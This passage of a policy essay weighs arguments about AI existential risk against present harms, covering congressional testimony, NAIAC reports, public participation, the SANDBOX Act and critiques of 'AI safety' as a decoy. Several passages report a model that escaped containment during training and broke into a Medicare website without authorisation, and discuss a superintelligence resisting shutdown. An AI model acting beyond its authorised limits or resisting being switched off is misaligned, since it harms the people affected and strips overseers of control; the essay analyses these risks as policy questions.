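Haven told the senators that doomsday scenarios "should not distract Congress" from legislating on present harms. That advice matters only if distraction is a real danger. Burrell went further and thought the distraction served some of those giving the warnings. She noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the extinction statement soon after suggesting that European regulation might drive his company out of Europe. boyd and her co-authors later developed a similar suspicion into their account of AI safety as a decoy. But a self-interested warning can still be correct, and many of the other signatories had no AI company to protect.

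NAIAC took a position close to Haven's two months before she spoke. In its two-sentence *Statement* (2023), the committee said that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI", and gave the same warning about neglecting AI's benefits. Haven was a member, but the committee did not name the statement's authors.

Although the committee was worried about distraction, that same month it also published a longer paper on future dangers, based on a hearing held by its AI Futures working group. NAIAC's *Findings* (2023) lists a superintelligent AI that acts against human values among the long-term possibilities, and reports that experts' suggested remedies included "kill switches" for rogue systems.

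NAIAC's later paper on AI safety, *Findings & Recommendations* (2024), does list Haven among six contributors from the committee's working group. Much as she had, the committee called the evidence for catastrophic risks "for now, largely speculative", and it wanted more research. But it also told the new US AI Safety Institute to cover both near-term and long-term risks, and warned against stressing any one at the expense of the others, which applies to neglecting catastrophic risk as much as to dwelling on it.

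Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim on the public in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total and registered their plans in advance. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

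This is good evidence about public concern, but Haven was talking about Congress. Although a person can worry about two things at once, a Senate committee that spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend the same morning on hiring software. The experiments also measured reactions to only a few headlines, so they could not measure the effect of years of coverage.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a philosophical analysis, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the distraction argument into four supposed effects of talk about existential risk: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and shifts politicians' proposals towards the future too. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.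 They find the argument largely unsupported. For instance, ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk.

Their examples show that politicians did not stop addressing present harms, but not how much more those politicians might have done with fewer warnings about existential risk. The examples of Newsom and President Biden, whose executive order on AI they also cite, are weak evidence about Congress. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so they are not all neutral either. They concede that there may be some trade-offs between different kinds of risk. A more direct test would compare the hearings, staff time and bills that Congress gave to each subject before and after the warnings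 of spring 2023.

Haven's argument also contains a tension. If testing and impact assessments guard against both present and future harms, a senator who fears extinction has a reason to vote for them too. Distraction is then a serious problem mainly where the two concerns call for different remedies.

### Risks before deployment

Haven wants Congress to require testing before deployment, impact assessments and a "human in the loop". She particularly emphasises refusal, the freedom not to use AI or to stop using it, which she calls "an irreplaceable policy lever for those worried about AI's existential threat".

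Refusal works well against a system that somebody has to choose to use. A hospital can protect its patients from a biased diagnostic tool by declining to use it. But the Medicare breach happened "during internal training and evaluation", according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). No Australian agency had adopted the model, so none could have protected itself by refusing it. Testing before deployment would not have been enough either, since the model got out while OpenAI was still training and testing it. Developers need rules on how they contain a model during that work, and a law on the use of AI could omit such rules.

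Other parts of Haven's programme would have helped more. OpenAI told the Australian agency about the breach on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened. A duty to report incidents might have shortened the delay, depending on when OpenAI noticed the breach. Haven also wanted developers to consult the public during design and development, though this would do little to stop a model from breaking into a website.

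Testing also requires someone who can act on the result. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and found that it could break into a hardened network. OpenAI launched the model later that month with a "Critical" rating. The safeguards may well justify that decision, but the test result alone did not determine it.

Some advocates want government to step in earlier. The Center for AI Policy proposed that companies should need a licence before developing a new frontier model (one of the most advanced), and that a regulator should be able to pause dangerous projects. This would cover risks that rules on use miss. But the regulator would have to judge a model before anyone has built it, when evidence is scarcest, and Haven distrusts this kind of guesswork.

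Swoboda and colleagues raise a related difficulty in discussing the claim that humanity will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. They have more confidence in the chances that come before anyone builds a superintelligence than in later ones, such as switching it off, because a system far more capable than people might find ways to defeat such measures. Deciding later to stop using hiring software is nearly as good as never starting, but if a system could resist being switched off, the only reliable decision would be not to build it. Haven's statement deals with decisions about use.

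### What alignment leaves out

Haven's last premise is that an aligned system can still do harm. Developers usually call a system aligned if it behaves as they intended, so a system can be "perfectly aligned with malign purposes of developers or governments", she told the senators, and better engineering would only make it serve those purposes more reliably. An aligned system can also serve a company's profits at the expense of democracy, which she thinks happened with social media. She wanted Congress to ask whose values a system reflects, and to give the public a say through the kind of participation she has promoted since.

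She is right that no technical method can settle whether a purpose is just, but that doesn't make technical alignment less important. A legislature that wanted AI to serve democratically chosen ends would still need systems that reliably followed instructions. In the Medicare case, the model acted in ways that neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had authorised, so people didn't need a theory of whose values should prevail to see that something had gone wrong.

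Haven also objected that humanity is too diverse to have one "best outcome" to align with. This is a strong objection to a company that claims to know what is good for everyone, but a much weaker one to efforts to prevent extinction, because most people want to stay alive even if they disagree about nearly everything else.

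## Public control of AI: Haven's programme and boyd's critique

If engineers can't settle what AI should be for, Haven thinks the public should. Besides electing politicians who will regulate AI, the people a system affects should, in her view, have a say in its design and use and be able to refuse it.

In *Democratizing AI*, a policy brief for the institute, the law professor Michele Gilman (2023) defined public participation as measures that let the people a system is most likely to affect influence its design and deployment, "including decision-making power". This power distinguishes participation from consultation, since a tenant who has it can stop her landlord from installing a new camera rather than only tell him she dislikes it.

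### Consultation and the power to refuse

Gilman's main example of refusal comes from Atlantic Plaza Towers, a rent-stabilised building in Brooklyn. In 2019 the landlord told tenants that facial recognition would replace their keys. The tenants feared that it would often fail to recognise women and people of colour, and that the landlord would use the data to evict people. They protested, hired lawyers and filed a formal complaint, and the landlord dropped the plan. Gilman suggests that consulting the tenants first might have avoided the dispute. That may be so, but they won without any participation procedure, and most people who face a new system have no lawyers.

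Federal law requires states to seek "stakeholder input" when they adopt the apps that track home care workers' hours and locations. But it doesn't define the term, and Gilman reports that states left out labour and disability advocates. One carer, Nancy Morrell, could not get into her app for several weeks, and her pay came late.

Gilman wants a statute that defines participation and gives people an enforceable right to it. Officials would have to consult the public before making up their minds, and say which decisions were still open. They would also budget for practical help such as childcare, transport and technical advisers. She models this on American environmental law, and cites a National Academies review which found that public participation was associated with better decisions on average. This correlation doesn't establish that participation improved the decisions, since agencies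 that consult well may also do other things well.

Companies have found uses for the weaker kind of participation. *Going public* (2023), a study of commercial AI labs, found piecemeal efforts that gave participants no power over decisions. Yet *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reports that industry practitioners value participation because it improves products, speeds up innovation and raises profits. Data & Society's *Shaping AI Systems By Shifting Power* (2023) warns of "participation washing", in which a show of involvement hides the fact that harmful conditions have not changed.

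A power to refuse can block a useful system as easily as a harmful one. It is also hard to decide whose refusal should count when a system affects many people. The tenants of a building are easy to list, but a general-purpose chatbot affects people in every country, and some of them want what others would reject. Gilman recognises part of this problem, noting that a citizens' jury, in which experts brief a small group that then deliberates and votes, tends to have more influence than a survey but leaves nearly everyone out. She suggests combining methods, which includes more people but doesn't settle who should prevail when, for example, patients want a diagnostic tool and nurses don't.

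### What the working group recommended

Haven was at first in a minority on NAIAC. In *Member Perspective* (2023), Haven, Liz O'Sullivan and two colleagues wrote as individual members that the committee should base its work on a framework of rights, such as the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The same four made up a working group on rights-respecting AI, co-chaired by Haven and O'Sullivan. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had published a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. The group's proposal, NAIAC's *Implementing the NIST AI RMF With a Rights-Respecting Approach* (2023), explained how to use this guide with rights in mind, but it carried a disclaimer on the front that it was not a formal recommendation.

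In February 2024 the working group on rights, trust and safety held a public briefing on baseline standards for data transparency in AI, recorded in NAIAC's *Proceedings* (2024). NAIAC made formal recommendations in May, in the paper on AI safety that the group helped to prepare. It asked for a broad definition of safety and recommended that the federal government fund research on how to test AI, especially for effects that appear only once people use a system. The committee cited a review in which 86 per cent of evaluations of generative AI examined what a system could do rather than how people interacted with it or how it affected society. In the meantime, it said, the government should use existing methods, including impact assessments and public participation.

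This is sensible advice, but it gives the public much less than Gilman does, because it only lists participation among other safety practices and gives nobody a right to say no.

NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) lists proposals from the full committee that reappeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order, including a chief AI officer for each agency and wider use of the NIST guide. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which lends some support to Gilman's preference for statutes over relying on officials' goodwill.

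### Illiberalism and the sandbox

In October 2024 Haven and Ami Fields-Meyer warned in *Foreign Policy* that AI was moving toward illiberalism. An illiberal government may hold elections, but it weakens the rights, courts and independent press that restrain it. The article, "AI's Alarming Trend Toward Illiberalism", extends Haven's point in her Senate statement that a perfectly aligned system can serve a malign government.

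If they are right, participation works best where people need it least. A city council that fears losing the next election may listen to residents about facial recognition, but a government that wants to watch its opponents won't ask them first. Enforceable rights protect people better than public meetings do, though only while the courts remain independent.

Haven has also opposed the SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025. A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out products under relaxed rules while regulators watch. Cruz's bill would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal regulations. The Senate had already voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, as Hendrix recounts in *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes Program to Waive Federal Regulations*. The SANDBOX Act was still a proposal in January, when Kraus (2026) analysed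 it in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*.

The bill conflicts with Haven's request to Congress that developers test and document their systems before releasing them to the public. Consumer groups object mainly to its defaults. A company gets its waiver automatically if an agency fails to act within 90 days, according to Public Citizen's *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block*. An understaffed agency could therefore waive a safety rule by missing the deadline. Waivers could last up to a decade, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Letter Opposing S.2750 (Cruz)*.

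Cruz replied that a sandbox "is not a free pass" and that AI companies would still have to follow the same laws as everyone else, according to Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI ‘Sandbox’ to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025). This is hard to reconcile with a bill whose purpose is to exempt them from some regulations. A better defence is that some rules predate AI and forbid harmless things, and that nobody can find out which ones without experimenting. National Taxpayers Union's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025) accepts that reasoning, but only for a sandbox designed to help regulators learn and then change the rules, rather than mainly to promote growth. Haven's side also needs to answer this milder proposal, since it would produce some of the evidence she wants.

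### AI Civics

Data & Society (2026) launched AI Civics, a public education programme, on 12 May to try to give people more control over AI. The programme will run for two years with $2 million from Humanity AI, a group of philanthropic funders. It starts with libraries, in partnership with the Digital Public Library of America, and will then seek out unions, faith groups and schools. Meg Young, a researcher on AI governance, leads it. It aims to lay the groundwork for a national coalition whose members know how to influence local decisions about AI. At the launch, Haven said it was up to society to choose what part AI would play in the future.

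AI literacy courses usually teach people to use AI tools, often to make them more employable. AI Civics would teach them how decisions about those tools get made and where they can intervene. A parent might learn to check a chatbot's answers to homework questions in a literacy course, but in a civics course would learn to find out who on the school board approves the chatbot's contract and when it comes up for renewal. Data & Society's *Building Civic Strength for an AI Era* (2026) gives examples of people who already intervene, including workers who bargain over AI in their contracts and activists who use local permits to influence the building of data centres. The essay also argues that literacy courses blame workers for unemployment that has wider causes.

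The institute says that the public asked for this, citing feedback from events it held with the New York Public Library in autumn 2025, but people who attend talks about AI are probably keener on civic action than most. The programme is too new to have results. A reasonable test would be whether it leads any partner community to change or cancel a purchase, or to win conditions on a data centre. Local action can affect where companies put AI and who buys it, but has little effect on how they train it.

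### boyd's objection to prophecy

boyd agrees that AI's future depends on choices, and has spent several years attacking people who talk as though it didn't. Her target is technological determinism, the belief that a technology itself fixes its effects on society. boyd (2024), in *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, reduced it to "if x, then y". By that standard, "social media will destroy democracy" is as deterministic as the promise that social media will connect the world. Critics fall into the trap as readily as salesmen, she thinks, partly because funders and editors reward dramatic predictions.

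She argues that new technologies make some futures more likely and others less so, much as chemotherapy changes a patient's chances without determining the outcome.

This is a good objection to people who claim to know the future, but it does not apply to many of the people who worry about existential risk. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent is making the kind of probabilistic claim that boyd recommends. She wrote that both the best and the worst cases "could happen".

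In *We Need an Interventionist Mindset*, boyd (2025) asked policymakers to approach technology the way a doctor approaches treatment. A doctor chooses a treatment, checks whether it worked, looks for side effects and adjusts. She wanted policymakers to give up looking for "solutions", which assume that one law or product can settle a question for good. Her criticism covers some laws meant to restrain the industry. She and the legal scholar María Angel coined "techno-legal solutionism" for laws that order companies to fix social harms through better design. In the boyd and Doyuran interview, she said that her own interventions "may backfire – they often do", and that one then tries again.

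Haven asked Congress to require a "human in the loop", but boyd argues that such a person often has no real power to overrule the machine and serves mainly to take the blame when it fails. Her exception is Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 after geese disabled its engines. He had the skill and confidence to reject the controllers' advice, partly because he also retrained pilots for emergencies. boyd goes too far in blaming automation for an increase in accidents, since flying has become far safer over the decades in which cockpits were automated. But her main point stands, and a law requiring a human without giving that person time, training and authority would achieve little.

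A sandbox trial with a time limit, a measured result and an obligation to stop if it goes badly would also be an intervention in boyd's sense. Brookings' *Experimenting with experimentation* proposes something similar, a short government-run trial that tests a new product and a new rule together. Cruz's automatic, renewable waivers are a poor fit for boyd's approach because nobody has to learn anything before a waiver begins.

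The approach works less well for permanent harms, such as extinction, than for mistakes a city can correct by cancelling a contract for bad software. Medicine deals with irreversible harm by requiring trials before a drug goes on sale and stopping a trial when patients start to die. boyd's analogy would therefore allow quite strict controls on dangerous AI, though she doesn't draw that conclusion.

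### Five decoys

By 2026 boyd objected more to the debates about bad predictions than to the predictions themselves. In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) describe a "Project of AI", in which investors, companies and their allies gain control of money, chips, data centres and labour. They also describe five decoys, which are debates about AI that draw attention away from who gains wealth and power from it.

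The ontological decoy is the argument over what AI really is. Vertesi and colleagues think this argument can never end, because a vague term suits those who use it to sell things. When money moved towards AI in 2023, academics and charities had to present their work as about AI, or against it, to get funding. AI Civics, which received $2 million from an AI fund, fits that description fairly well, although this doesn't show that the institute changed its views to get the money. But definitions sometimes matter, as in New York City's hiring law, where a tighter definition would have put more employers under scrutiny.

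The inevitability decoy leads people to accept that advanced AI is coming and to argue only about when it will arrive or which country will win the race. Vertesi and colleagues compare the forecasts to the Second Coming, which can keep believers committed without a date, so the forecasts needn't come true to have an effect. Belief in them makes risky investments look necessary and makes local opposition to a data centre look as if it can only delay the inevitable.

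The disruption decoy covers the debate about how many jobs AI will destroy. While people argue about the number, firms blame AI for ordinary restructuring and move work to countries with weaker oversight. American companies that praised disruption also tried to shut out the Chinese developer DeepSeek when its cheaper model disrupted them. These observations are fair, but the authors also play down the technology itself, attributing the upheaval to networks of power and not to "an effective chatbot or sloppy video generator". That description dated quickly, since AI that can break into a well-defended company network matters a great deal whoever owns it, as would AI that could do most office work.

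The regulatory decoy appears when powerful companies ask for rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license AI developers, though he later went along with President Trump's deregulation. The authors note that established firms can use such rules to keep out newcomers. They also criticise the EU's AI Act for often letting firms assess the risks of their own systems. They view the EU's Digital Markets Act more favourably because it restricts how dominant "gatekeeper" companies deal with others, and they want higher taxes on capital gains and stronger antitrust enforcement. These measures are also regulation, so their objection is to rules that govern products but leave the market alone.

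### The safety decoy

Their account of safety matters most for the debate about existential risk. "AI safety" can mean that a system is reliable and doesn't harm its users, or it can mean preventing a superintelligence from destroying humanity. Vertesi and colleagues say that companies exploit the ambiguity, offering different meanings to investors, the public and critics. The argument they object to goes roughly like this:

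1. AI far more capable than people is coming whatever anyone does.
2. It could destroy humanity.
3. So somebody must invest heavily in making it safe.
4. The companies building it have the most expertise, so they are best placed to do so.

A warning about the industry's product thus becomes a reason to give the industry more money and authority. The authors cite OpenAI's 2023 promise to operate as if the risks were existential, and note that most of Anthropic's leaders left OpenAI because they thought it took such risks too lightly. Each company can present itself as the responsible one while both keep building AI. Safety also becomes a selling point, and public worry subsides.

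The first and fourth steps deserve the suspicion. The first is true only if people choose to make it true, and they could choose otherwise. The fourth relies on companies to judge their own conduct, which the institute's researchers have long refused to count as accountability. But the second step could be true even if both are false. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book the paper cites as part of this tradition, believe superintelligence would kill everyone and conclude that no company should be allowed to build it, which goes against the industry's interests.

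The paper also objects that the executives left to judge AI's existential risk are the people who will suffer least from AI. This objection is strong for harms such as pollution and job losses, which fall mostly on other people, but weak for extinction, because the executives would die too.

Whether a warning is true also doesn't depend on who profits from it. boyd should appreciate this, since her biography in March 2025 still listed her as a researcher at Microsoft, one of the companies whose power the paper criticises. Her job doesn't refute her argument any more than Altman's refutes his.

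### A problem for the institute

Vertesi and colleagues extend their criticism to participation. Consulting the people whom AI may affect "feeds rather than resists the Project of AI", they write, because it brings more people into shaping a future that everyone treats as settled. The institute had warned about insincere participation, but this objection covers sincere participation too. They also doubt the value of making algorithms more transparent or fair, which is much of what boyd and the institute worked on for years. In *New Paper Alert (plus a fun talk involving youth + AI)*, boyd (2026) wrote that "we won't create accountability by futzing with the technical affordances".

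Haven's best defence is that participation can include the right to refuse a technology. Residents have more or less accepted a police camera if they may only suggest improvements to it, but not if they can reject it. The objection therefore applies to the consultation that Gilman also criticises, and much less to participation as she defines it. Whether it applies to AI Civics could depend on the activity. A campaign over a data centre permit deals directly with the infrastructure that worries boyd, while a library workshop on the city's new chatbot might only help people get used to it.

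### What would count against the thesis

A theory that fits every possible outcome doesn't predict any of them. Suppose that Congress considers strict tests for advanced AI. Under such a theory, if the companies support the bill, they are writing rules to suit themselves, and if they oppose it, they are using their power to escape oversight. Critics who call the tests too weak are keeping attention on technical details, and if nobody objects, the companies expand without opposition.

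In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's bill on catastrophic AI risk, which the governor then vetoed. If talk of catastrophe simply served the industry, one would expect its largest companies to welcome the bill that such talk produced. Someone who holds that view could answer that the fight still drew attention away from the companies' finances, but at some point they have to say what evidence would change their mind.

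The authors' best answer is that a decoy need not be intended. They write of misdirection "intentional or not", and accept that well-meaning critics created some of the decoys. On this view, companies' motives and even their lobbying positions matter less than the decoy's effect on everyone else's attention. The test is whether money and infrastructure come under scrutiny. The authors ask researchers to study who finances the data centres, who controls the chips, and what investors demand in return.

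The test does at least distinguish between cases. New York's bias audits fail it, because an employer can publish every ratio without anyone learning who profits from the software. The Digital Markets Act meets it, as does Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal to put large clusters of AI chips under international control. The test's proponents would therefore have to accept that one of the most extreme forms of existential worry is not a decoy.

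Failing the test shows only that a debate leaves out money, but the thesis also requires that the debate protect the money. Vertesi and colleagues support that second claim with theory and examples but no measurements. An experiment like the one Hoes and Gilardi ran on immediate harms could test whether people who read about AI catastrophe become less interested in antitrust or in who owns the data centres. If they became more interested, that would count against the claim that safety is a decoy. Some debates also ought to leave money out, since an engineer checking whether a reactor will melt down doesn't need to know who holds the shares.
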